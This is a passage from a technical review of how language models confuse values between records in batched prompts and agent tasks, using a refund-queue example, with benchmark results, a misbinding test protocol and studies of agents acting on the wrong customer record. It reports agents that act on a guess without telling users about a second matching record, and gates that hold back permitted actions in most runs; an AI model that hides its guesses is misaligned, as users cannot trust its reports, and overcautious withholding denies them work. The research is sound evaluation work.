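This is good evidence that length alone did little harm in these tests, but weaker evidence that items interfere with each other. The exact-total score falls as items are added even if the model's error rate is constant, so some correlation with the number of items was inevitable. The padding was also easy to ignore because it was labeled and always the same. A long, real refund request might mention other orders, amounts and people that the model could mistake for the right ones.

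Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, avoid the problem of exact totals by asking one question at a time. Each question came with 20 paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, only two to four of which were needed for the answer. The researchers removed some of the unneeded paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from the same articles, so the prompt stayed the same length and the needed facts stayed in similar positions. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored up to 10% better with fewer paragraphs, while Qwen2 was unaffected.

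Accuracy depended on the kind of document as well as the number. The 20 paragraphs were all about the question's topic. When Levy and colleagues added random Wikipedia paragraphs instead, the larger models did better as the number of paragraphs grew. This suggests that extra documents lower accuracy when they resemble the right one, as requests in a refund queue nearly always do. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

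*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) used competing text that is closer to a list of records. Five open models of up to 3 billion parameters had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With neutral text around the statement, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the same space was filled with statements in the same format about randomly chosen nouns, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

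Most of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Across the five models, accuracy was 97% to 100% when the prompt contained no such statement and 25% to 52% when it contained at least one. But the prompt doesn't indicate which code is correct, so even a model that read every statement perfectly would have to guess, and with one conflicting statement it would be right half the time. The low scores therefore reflect an ambiguous question at least as much as a failure to read.

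For a batch, the more relevant finding is that statements about other nouns did almost no harm. This finding comes mainly from short prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival. Prompts of 512 tokens held about 40 statements. The nouns were also easy to tell apart, unlike Jensen and Jansen. On this evidence, an agent would be more likely to refund Marta Jansen the $95.00 she first asked for than the amount due to Dana Whitfield or Priya Nair.

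Liu also measured the models' attention to the correct statement. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right code fell, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. The result is consistent with a lookup that blends values in proportion to their attention weights. However, Liu did not alter the attention, so the result doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

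Prompt length does reduce accuracy in some conditions. On a test of general knowledge, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while the same amount of neutral text reduced it by less than 2 points. Length may also reduce accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning, which Liu's lookups and Chen and colleagues' simple counts don't test much.

### Questions about a whole collection

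Many questions about a batch concern all of its records, such as how many customers complained about late delivery. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. One half uses short texts that are easy to classify, each with a user ID and a date. A model may have to say which label is most common, how often one user's texts have a given label, or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells they cast in an episode.

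Most models scored below 50% on Oolong with inputs of 128,000 tokens, even though it gives partial credit for wrong counts. A count that is off by one earns 75% of the credit, and one that is off by five earns 24%. The models must have lost most of their points in finding the relevant texts and adding them up, rather than in classifying them. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct label for every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and no more for long inputs than for short ones.

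Some models lost points because they didn't answer. On the classification half at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of tokens while still reasoning in 45% of cases, and each of those scored zero. GPT-5.2 tried to answer only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 tried 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 only about 17%, even though GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it tried.

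Long lists also make it hard for models to notice what is missing. Sileo (2025), in *Attention Overflow*, asked models to name the missing number in a shuffled range, or to recommend films that were not already on a user's list. At around 100 items, the best models of mid-2024 began to suggest items already on the list. To avoid this, a model has to compare its suggestion with every item at once, and Sileo calls the failure to do so attention overflow. An agent looking for customers who have not yet had a refund could make the same mistake and refund someone twice, though this would not be a misbinding.

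### When batching improves answers

The other items in a prompt sometimes improve accuracy. Li and colleagues had models predict how a person would answer a survey question from a profile and some of that person's earlier answers. They compared one question per prompt with groups of related questions, using four surveys, four models and three amounts of background information. Grouping raised accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the least background information, for example, accuracy on the British survey rose from 48.6% to 54.5%. Grouping also cut prompt tokens per question by 58% on average.

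Accuracy was usually highest with moderate batches, around 8 to 16 questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and levelled off or fell slightly with very large ones. Random groups did worse than groups of related questions. Part of the gain may come from extra evidence rather than from batching, because the model could answer each question using earlier answers selected for any question in the group.

In these batches, unlike in a refund queue, every question in a prompt was about the same person. A prediction that someone is religious helps predict that person's views on marriage, so it's right for one answer to influence the next. If the prompt mixed several people, it would be wrong for one person's answers to influence another's. The study supports putting all of Marta Jansen's messages into one prompt, but not adding messages from a different customer, Marta Jensen.

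Reasoning models can benefit from batching even when the questions are unrelated. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 up to 15 questions at a time from 13 benchmarks. Going from one question to 15 cut the reasoning per question from 2,950 to 710 tokens and raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%.

One reason is that the models sometimes overthink single questions. Asked to join the last letters of five names, DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer within a few hundred tokens. It then generated over 5,000 more tokens questioning that answer, and the call timed out before returning one. When the prompt also contained similar questions, it answered all of them briefly. Telling a model to think less worked less well than batching. When Srivastava and colleagues told o1 to use at most 100 tokens for reasoning on a number puzzle,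 its accuracy fell from 96% to 45%, whereas it stayed at 96% in a batch of 15.

The average gain is less general than it looks. Over a third of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from one scientific-table benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose by only one point. Each benchmark also had just 100 questions. The benefit seems to depend on batch size, too. On the classification half of Oolong, where a prompt can hold hundreds of texts, DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of the reasoning traces that Bertsch and colleagues examined. It apparently tried to label every text in turn, which used up its available tokens.

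### Why these scores say little about misbinding

Few of these studies can show whether a wrong answer was the correct answer for another record. Suppose the refund agent gives Marta Jensen's $312.50 to Marta Jansen and Jansen's $87.25 to Jensen. The five refunds still add up to $607.74, so a test that checks only the total would mark the batch correct. The same test would mark the batch wrong if the agent matched every amount to the right customer but added them incorrectly.

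Labels for single items are more informative than totals, but most of the tasks have too few possible labels for anyone to tell where a wrong one came from. If a model calls a positive review negative, it may have misjudged that review, used another review's label or skipped a line, and the published error counts don't distinguish these causes.

Oolong's questions about particular users come closer to testing bindings, because the model must connect each text with the person who wrote it. But a wrong count for one user could mean that the model included someone else's texts or that it missed some of the user's own. Liu's four-digit codes would be distinctive enough to trace, but the experiment recorded only the probability the model assigned to the right code, not which wrong code was most probable.

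## Tracing a wrong value to the record it came from

To trace a wrong value, an experimenter has to record the model's answer and compare it with the rest of the prompt. The largest experiments that do this ask the model for one of several values that the same item has had over time. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts recall of a later value, and retroactive interference when later material disrupts recall of an earlier one.

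### Overwritten values

Wang and Sun traced the wrong answers in their test of 46 repeatedly updated keys, such as "landform". With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the latest. With more updates, wrong answers came from much further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, although many wrong answers were still among the key's first few values.

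When Wang and Sun inserted a line telling the models to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy hardly improved, but the wrong answers changed and clustered on the values just before that line. The models seem to have understood the task, because they could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream, but stating this did not help them retrieve it.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* tested recall of both the first and latest values. With 300 values per key, the 39 models with complete results averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. The paper also sorted more than 15,000 errors from 54 models by where the wrong value came from.

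| Error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Nearly all the wrong values were other versions of the same record, like the $95.00 that Marta Jansen first asked for. Less than 1% of errors were misbindings, in which the model gave a value from a different key. Misbinding could still be common in batches, because each value in the test fits only one key. A model can tell that "harpsichord" is not a landform without remembering which key it came with, whereas in a refund list any amount could belong to any customer.

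The low share of invented values is more convincing. Each key had a pool of 478 to 624 possible values, so with 300 updates, between 48% and 63% of the pool had appeared in the prompt. A model guessing at random from the pool would give unseen values about as often as seen ones. Wrong values from the same key outnumbered invented ones by at least 50 to 1, so the models were clearly drawing on the prompt. Wang and Sun found more invented values at high loads but give no overall rate. The later paper excluded runs in which answers could be extracted for fewer than half of the keys, which may have removed some of the worst breakdowns.

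Its evidence on where in the history the errors came from is weaker. With three values per key, the wrong answers had an average position of 0.72 for questions about the first value and 0.12 for questions about the latest. The paper concludes that the two tasks have opposite biases. But if the scale runs from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last, picking one of the two wrong values at random would give averages of 0.75 and 0.25. Only the second result differs much from chance, and it suggests a preference for the first value over the second.

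The paper also reports that over 97% of wrong retrievals carried no sign of doubt. The only sign it describes is an explicit refusal. When asked for the latest value, models refused explicitly in 8.6% of the cases where they gave no value, and they never did so when asked for the first. About 45% of all the errors were missing values, which a program can easily detect. The dangerous errors are the other half, in which the model gave a plausible old value and nothing marked it as wrong.

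Models differed widely in how often they gave the latest value. Averaged over all loads on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 91% of the time, GPT-5 53%, and the early reasoning model o1 and o4-mini both 12%. The 12% score is exactly what a model would get if it were always right with three values per key and always wrong with ten or more. Such an abrupt drop may have a technical cause, like answers running out of tokens. Newer models do well on replaced values in StateBench, so outdated values are probably less of a problem now than these averages suggest.

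### Misbinding and invention in images

Xu and colleagues could trace mix-ups between objects because their benchmark, InstaBind-Lite, records the colour and place of every object in a group. Each question asks what colour the object in a given place is, where the object of a given colour is, what colour an object's neighbour is, or whether a statement such as "the middle car is red" is true. A wrong answer that matches no object in the group counts as invention, not misbinding.

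The seven models invented answers to a similar share of questions, between 6.9% and 9.7%, but their misbinding rates varied almost sixfold. The weaker models' additional errors were therefore mostly misbindings, as expected if binding is a separate skill from recognizing colours.

However, the overall figures make misbinding look more common than it is. When a question asks for a place, almost any wrong answer is the place of another object. In yes-or-no questions, the model doesn't supply a value. Xu and colleagues separately report results for the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour, and the last column below is calculated from those.

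| Model | Misbinding as share of all errors | Share of errors on colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75% | 66% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67% | 57% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 66% | 58% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 50% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 29% | 25% |

Some of these matches must be coincidences. If there were ten equally likely colours and every object in a group had a different one, a random wrong colour would match another object about 28% of the time. The five open models are well above that rate. Qwen3-VL-Plus is only slightly above it and Gemini is slightly below, so their errors on colour questions may have little to do with binding. This comparison is rough, because colours in photographs are not equally common and models confuse similar shades.

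The share of misbindings that came from an adjacent object ranged from 77% to 85%. Even Gemini's interval, from 74% to 83%, lies above the roughly 60% expected by chance, so neighbours seem to cause extra errors. But part of the excess may come from the questions about neighbours. If a model is asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car and repeats "red", its answer counts as a misbinding from an adjacent object.

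### Why similar objects interfere

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to interference between shared codes for features, as in the binding problem in psychology. If so, errors should depend on what the objects have in common as well as how many there are.

In a search task much like Treisman and Gelade's, four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, had to say whether a picture contained a certain shape among 4 to 50 others. The models were always right when the target was the only green shape, however many red shapes surrounded it. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

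In another experiment, the models had to list every object in a picture. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each picture, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Similarly, a model reading complaints about a damaged lamp, a damaged chair and a late chair could report a late lamp.

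The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. This fits the account, but Campbell and colleagues scored each list by how many edits would correct it and did not record whether a wrong feature came from another object. To vary the number of triplets, they also varied how many different colours and shapes a scene contained, so this variety may explain part of the effect.

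Separating the objects helped some of the models. Campbell and colleagues showed three pairs of objects either in one picture or in three pictures, one after another. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials with one picture and in 100% with three. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Ultra 1.5 were already perfect with one picture. GPT-4v improved even though the three pictures were in the same context and it could see every object in both conditions.

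*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the interference inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The vectors for two objects were partly alike if the objects shared a colour or a shape. The pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected if objects share codes for colour and shape, and 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination has its own code. When the model searched for a target, its attention to other objects went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. The study did not alter this attention to see whether the errors changed, so its role in causing them remains an inference.

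They then trained one version of the model to "point", writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another before answering, and another version to answer directly. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When the pictures contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. In a counting task with at most ten objects in training, the direct version fell to 0% accuracy on pictures with more objects, while the pointing version still did well. Both versions had trouble counting objects in photographs.

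Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. They infer this from accuracy, because their tests score only whether a target is present or how many objects there are, and they do not trace individual wrong features. Telling a model to list the objects first is less dependable. When Xu and colleagues did this, InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.0% to 9.7%, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 23 points.

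One of the pointing experiments suggests how a model can lose its place in a list. In Molmo-7B, a model already trained to point, the researchers replaced the attention at one object with the attention from an object later in the sequence. The model then tended to write the later object's coordinates and continue from there, skipping the objects in between. A refund agent whose attention jumped ahead could likewise skip several requests, even if all its bindings were correct.

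Other work measures how much binding information a model's vectors contain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, write *F* for the list of features in a scene, *O* for the list of objects and *Z* for the model's representation. The share of binding information that the representation contains, beyond the features themselves, is

β\* = 1 − H(*O* | *Z*, *F*) / H(*O* | *F*),

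where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. Both scenes have the same four features, so knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about the objects. A representation that contains only the features has a β\* of 0, and one that settles which scene it is has a β\* of 1.

Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate how much binding information is in the vectors of vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute a vector for each. The patch vectors together contained almost all of the binding information, but the single vector that summarizes the whole picture contained less than half. A model can therefore represent the bindings correctly and still lose them when it compresses many objects into one vector.

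The interference account only partly applies to text. It correctly predicts that models confuse keys more often when the keys share more words, as Enouen and Galhotra found. But Ravulapalli and Chadha found that similarity between the vectors for names barely predicted which lookups would fail. Records in text are also easier for a model to separate than objects in a picture, because each record has its own stretch of tokens and a clear place in the order. In a picture, the model must first work out where one object ends and the next begins. Error rates for images are therefore a poor guide to error rates for tickets or patient notes.

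### People who share a name

Tests with namesakes resemble the case of the two Martas more closely. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models up to five short Wikipedia passages about different people, places or works with the same name, and asked questions such as which state "Judge Day" was born in. A complete answer had to name each judge and the matching state. The table breaks down GPT-4's answers to 500 questions, first without examples and then with two examples of complete answers in the prompt.

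| Answer | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39% | 59% |
| Some answers missing, the rest with their owners | 25% | 24% |
| Several answers, not all with their owners | 21% | 13% |
| One answer, without its owner | 12% | 3% |
| No answer | 3% | 1% |

The third row contains what Lee and colleagues call merged answers, which they consider the most harmful. Llama2-7b, for instance, wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Both sets of dates are correct, but they belong to two different senators, and the answer leads a reader to think they were one man.

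GPT-4 scored 0.82 when it saw one passage and 0.47 when it saw several, on a measure that credits an answer only if it appears with the entity it belongs to. The drop overstates how often GPT-4 confused entities, because with one passage it had only one answer to give and the shared name was enough to identify the entity. Giving GPT-4 two examples raised its score with several passages to 0.65, so the lower score was partly due to a lack of guidance on how complete its answer should be.

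Full swaps seem to have been rare. Lee and colleagues note that their score would miss an answer that swapped two judges' states, but they found no such case in the 600 outputs they read. If the outputs were independent, this would put the rate of full swaps below about 0.5%. It doesn't rule out one-way errors, in which only one value is assigned to the wrong record. The passages also had distinct titles, such as "Charles Bernard Day", which a model could copy along with the answer. Two tickets from customers both named Marta Jansen would have no such distinguishing label unless they included an account number.

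Chiang and Lee studied the same problem in longer texts. They took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people, and had models write a biography from five retrieved passages. A biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him a namesake's physics degree. Every fact in it had support somewhere in Wikipedia, so its FActScore was 100%.

The adapted metric scored the same text at 71% because it groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the one real person who best matches each group, and checks every fact in the group against that person's page alone. The same procedure would work for a summary of several patients. A checker would group the statements about each patient and compare them with that patient's notes only, so a diagnosis taken from another patient's notes would count as unsupported.

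MRCR, a long-context test from OpenAI, more closely resembles a queue of similar requests. A long conversation contains several identically worded requests, such as for a poem on one topic, and the model has to repeat one of the responses, for example the second poem. Wang and Sun object that such tests get harder mainly because the prompts get longer, so the scores combine search difficulty with interference from similar items. It is also impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the model returned the third poem or garbled the second, but comparing the output with every poem in the conversation would show which happened.

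### A test for a batch of records

Error rates on Wikipedia passages or coloured cars are a poor guide to the error rate on a company's own tickets, but anyone who can run a model on a few hundred batches of those tickets can measure misbinding directly.

1. Replace the attribute in question with values that no two records share, such as refund amounts with unusual cents.
2. Give the model each record alone, several times, and keep the records it always gets right. This is the single-record baseline.
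3. Put the same records in batches with the same instructions. For every wrong answer, note which other record, if any, has that value.
4. Repeat the batches with the records in several random orders.
5. Where a wrong value matches another record, change the value in that record and run the batch again.

The baseline excludes records that the model would misread anyway, but it doesn't separate the effect of the other records from that of a longer prompt, which can also lower accuracy. A useful control replaces the other records with neutral text of the same length. If the errors remain, the other records did not cause them.

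The test needs many batches. If a model gets 1% of records wrong, collecting 60 errors takes about 6,000 answers, or 300 batches of 20. A single batch can also be very unrepresentative. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, accuracy on the latest value with 200 or more updates ranged from below 5% to above 85%, depending on the random sequence.

#### Correcting for chance

Sometimes the values have to stay as they are. Suppose each of 20 records has one of ten equally common refund reasons, and the model makes 60 errors. In 45 of them, the wrong reason matches another record in the batch. That looks like strong evidence of misbinding. But the probability that a random wrong reason matches at least one of the 19 other records is

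*c* = 1 − (9/10)¹⁹ ≈ 86%.

Random guessing would produce about 52 matches in 60 errors. The 45 observed matches are fewer than that, so they don't show that misbinding occurred.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many errors are real transfers. If a share *m* of the errors comes from other records and the remaining errors are random, the expected share of matches is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. Setting this equal to the observed share *s* gives

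*m* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A negative result means there are no more matches than chance would produce. The table applies the formula to 45 matches in 60 errors.

| Possible values | Chance of a random match | Matches expected by chance | Estimated share of real transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 52 | none detectable |
| 100 | 17% | 10 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 1 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 75% |

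The same 45 matches provide no useful evidence when there are ten possible values, but strong evidence when there are a thousand. In a batch of 20, increasing the number of possible values beyond a thousand strengthens the evidence only a little.

Real values are rarely equally common. If half of all customers complain about late delivery, a wrong "late delivery" will match some other record almost every time. An investigator can estimate the chance level by comparing the same 60 wrong values with batches of the same size that the model had not seen when it made the errors. If 45 match a record in their own batch and about 45 also match one in each unseen batch, the matches are coincidences. If only ten match in each unseen batch, many of the errors probably came from the prompt. The unseen batches should cover the same period and type of customer, or their values may differ for unrelated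 reasons.

#### Shuffling the records

Running the same requests in several random orders helps distinguish errors caused by position from errors caused by similar names. If Marta Jansen receives the amount from whichever request is next to hers, the model is probably confusing positions in the list. If she receives Marta Jensen's amount wherever the two requests appear, the similar names are the more likely cause. In that case, replacing "Jensen" with "Olsen" and leaving the amount unchanged should make the error less frequent.

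The share of transfers that come from adjacent records needs a separate comparison with chance. In a list of 20 records, a randomly chosen wrong record is next to the right one 10% of the time on average. If 40% of the transfers come from neighbours, position probably plays a part. The evaluator should first count each run of shifted rows as one error, since these runs would otherwise inflate the share of adjacent errors.

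#### Changing one neighbour's value

When a wrong value matches the value in another record, the error may have come from that record. Changing the matching value is a better test of the source because it is an experiment on the input. Suppose Marta Jansen's correct refund is $87.25, but the agent lists $312.50, which is Marta Jensen's amount. The evaluator changes only Jensen's amount, to $308.75, and asks the agent again.

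| New output for Jansen | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $308.75 | The value comes from Jensen's record |
| $312.50, which is no longer in the prompt | The earlier match was a coincidence |
| $87.25 | The original amount contributed to the error, or the output varies between runs |
| Some other amount | The error has another source, or the output varies between runs |

Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, each version of the prompt needs several runs. If Jansen's output is $308.75 in 12 of 20 runs with the changed amount and in none of 20 runs with the original, Jensen's record is almost certainly the source, because $308.75 was nowhere in the original prompt and a model choosing at random among 10,000 amounts would almost never produce it. The 20 runs with the original prompt also show how often the error occurs without any change, which is needed to interpret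 the last two rows of the table.

The new amount should resemble the old one in size and format. If the evaluator changed $312.50 to $9,000,000, the model might avoid the figure because it looks implausible, and the error would seem to have gone away. The evaluator can also change the amount in an unrelated record, such as Luis Ortega's. If Jansen's output changes just as often after that edit, the model is reacting to any change in the prompt rather than to Jensen's amount in particular.

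Changing a neighbouring record also reveals contamination that searching for matching values cannot find. To test whether a fraudulent-looking request makes the agent judge Priya Nair's claim more harshly, the evaluator can replace that request with an ordinary one and compare the agent's judgments of her claim over repeated runs.

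## When an agent acts on the wrong record

If an agent pays Marta Jansen's $87.25 into Marta Jensen's account, it has acted on the wrong record, but the payment alone doesn't show why. The error has three main possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | What happened | Misbinding in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Someone wrote "refund Marta", and the agent picked one of the two | No |
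| Hidden record | The agent searched for "Marta J", and the tool returned only Jensen's record | No |
| Wrong identifier | The agent found Jansen's record but put Jensen's account number into the payment | Yes |

When a request is ambiguous, nothing in the context shows which account is right. When a tool hides Jansen's record, her account number never reaches the model, so the model cannot have confused it with another. Only in a wrong-identifier error does a value move from one record to another inside the model's context. Most tests of wrong-entity actions use ambiguous requests or hidden records.

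### Ambiguous requests and the entity-aware gate

Suresh Babu and Indukuri mainly tested ambiguous requests. They wrote 60 single-step tasks about emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when several people have that name. Five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, did every task with six methods.

No model chose the wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs. With the four methods that told the model to act, it acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. Two of the four filtered the available tools, which hardly helped. One retrieved candidate records first, but this hardly helped either, because a better list of people called Alex doesn't show which one the user meant.

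With the simplest method, in which the model read the request and acted directly, the errors came from a few kinds of task.

| Task | Wrong-record actions |
|---|---|
| The right calendar event depends on time or context | 100% |
| Nothing identifies a single record | 100% |
| People or objects share a name | 20% |
| The same name appears in several systems | 20% |
| Near-duplicate records, similar accounts or several document versions | 0% |
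| Only one record fits | 0% |

The published percentages imply that eight calendar tasks and five truly ambiguous ones produced 65 of the 78 errors. Errors were almost inevitable in the truly ambiguous tasks, because the method called for an action and any action counted as wrong. The calendar errors are harder to interpret. Models often rescheduled an internal "launch sync" when the user meant another launch event. If five models disagree with the annotators in every calendar task, the models may share a weakness, or the requests may have been less clear than the annotators thought.

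The result for near-duplicates is more relevant to misbinding, because the model had to choose between records with very similar titles and supply the right identifier. It made no mistakes. Models therefore seem to handle similar records well when the request makes clear which record is meant and the list is short. Enouen and Galhotra found far more confusion between similar keys, but in much smaller models and much longer texts.

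The other two methods put a gate between choosing a tool and using it. The gate first determines which records the tool needs, such as a recipient for an email. For each mention *m* in the request, it gives every candidate record *e* a score *s*(*m*, *e*) from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. If *e*₁ has the highest score and *e*₂ the next highest, the agent may act only if

*s*(*m*, *e*₁) > τ and *s*(*m*, *e*₁) − *s*(*m*, *e*₂) > δ.

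The threshold τ stops the agent from acting on a weak match, and the margin δ stops it from acting on a near tie. This example uses invented scores, with τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

| Request | Best match | Runner-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund request 4" | Jansen, 0.97 | Jensen, 0.10 | The agent pays |
| "Refund Marta" | Jansen, 0.90 | Jensen, 0.90 | It asks, because of the tie |
| "Refund the man with the broken lamp" | Ortega, 0.45 | Whitfield, 0.05 | It asks, because the match is weak |

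The experiment used a structured prompt to have the model compare the candidates this way, without a separate program to calculate the scores. In the stricter version, the model also had to record its evidence for each choice.

| Method | Right action | Wrong record | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Gate | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26% | 0% | 74% |

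The gate eliminated wrong-record actions, but it also withheld action too often. Only 8% of the tasks required a question, so in 60% of runs the simpler gate withheld action even though the task had a right answer. The study reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if a single record fits the request. At least 75 of the gate's 205 questions must have concerned near-duplicates, similar accounts or document versions, where the direct method made no errors.

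Those 205 questions replaced 78 wrong actions, so on these tasks the gate is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a question. Paying a stranger easily meets that threshold. But ambiguous requests are probably rarer in ordinary work, where the gate would ask more questions for each error it prevents.

### Listed and counted matches

A gate can compare only the records it receives. If a search returns only Jensen's record, the gate has no runner-up to compare it with and may let the payment through. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a tool lists, counts or hides a second record.

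They wrote 16 tasks, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent could search for records, open one and take an irreversible action. Either one or two records matched the name, and when two did, acting without asking counted as an error. The researchers ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors and three newer models, usually 80 times per condition. The table shows how often the agents acted.

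| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
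| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Showing both records tests how an agent handles an ambiguous request, while showing one without any sign of the other tests how it handles a hidden record. Showing a count of the records falls between the two, because the agent knows that a second record exists but must open it to see what it contains.

The earlier agents often acted even when they could detect the second record. When asked separately how many reservations fitted, most gave the right number, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs with a count. The agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened the second record and in 74% of those in which they had not.

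Part of this gap may exist because cautious agents both look more and act less. But the same pattern appeared within one model. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, it opened the second record in 95% of runs, up from 8%. With two records, it acted in 3% of runs, down from 95%, though it still acted almost every time there was only one. The three newer models opened every counted record and never acted.

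Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record, adding a false assurance from the user, such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the count contradicted it. The newer models still never acted.

An undo function did not make the agents more open about their guesses. In a test with 13 earlier agents, several acted more often when they could undo the action. Of the 12 that acted on a counted match, 11 mentioned the other record to the user in at most half of those runs.

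### Why no agent can avoid a hidden record

Even the newer models acted almost every time when there was no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can do better only if it also asks more often when there is only one record.

Suppose there is one Sophia Silva in world A and there are two in world B, but every lookup available to the agent returns the same results in both. The agent starts with the same instructions, so each possible first move is equally likely in A and B. If it looks something up, it gets the same result, so each possible second move is equally likely too. This continues until the agent either acts or asks. If α is the probability that it acts before asking anything, then

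α(A) = α(B).

An agent that handles 96% of ordinary requests without asking a question will also act on 96% of requests where the tool hides a second match.

Lookups may give slight clues, such as an unusual identifier. In that case,

|α(A) − α(B)| ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of possible transcripts. If no set of transcripts is more than 5 percentage points likelier in one world than in the other, the agent's rates of acting cannot differ by more than 5 points either.

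The same argument applies to any added check that reads only the transcript, including a stricter prompt or a second model. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt telling agents to ask when several records fit. With a counted match, the prompt cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. With a hidden match, it made most agents much more hesitant but didn't help them tell when caution was necessary: each agent's rates of acting with one and two records stayed within 9 points of each other.

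Asking the user can identify the right record, but only if the answer distinguishes it from the others. If two customers named Marta Jansen share a zip code, confirming the name and zip code doesn't help.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

In the retail part of the tau-bench benchmark, agents serve a simulated shop's customers. They have a lookup that returns only the first customer with a given name and zip code. No two customers in the original data share both, so the flaw has no effect there. Zhao and colleagues took 87 tasks in which the customer gives a zip code but no email address, and added a second customer with the same name, city and zip code but a different street, email address and orders.

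Thirteen earlier agents did the tasks, while another model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the customer. In the runs below, the customer would give a street address if the agent asked. The researchers compared the original lookup with three others: a full list of matching accounts, a list with partly masked addresses such as "7** Park Avenue", and a street check. For the two lists, each figure is an average over both orderings of the customers.

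| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no second customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Original, other customer second | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Full list | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked list | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the original lookup, the outcome depended on which customer came first in the database. When the other customer came first, agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. In most of these, the agent never questioned whether it had the right account. The rate was similar, at 23.2%, when the simulated customer had no instruction about a street address.

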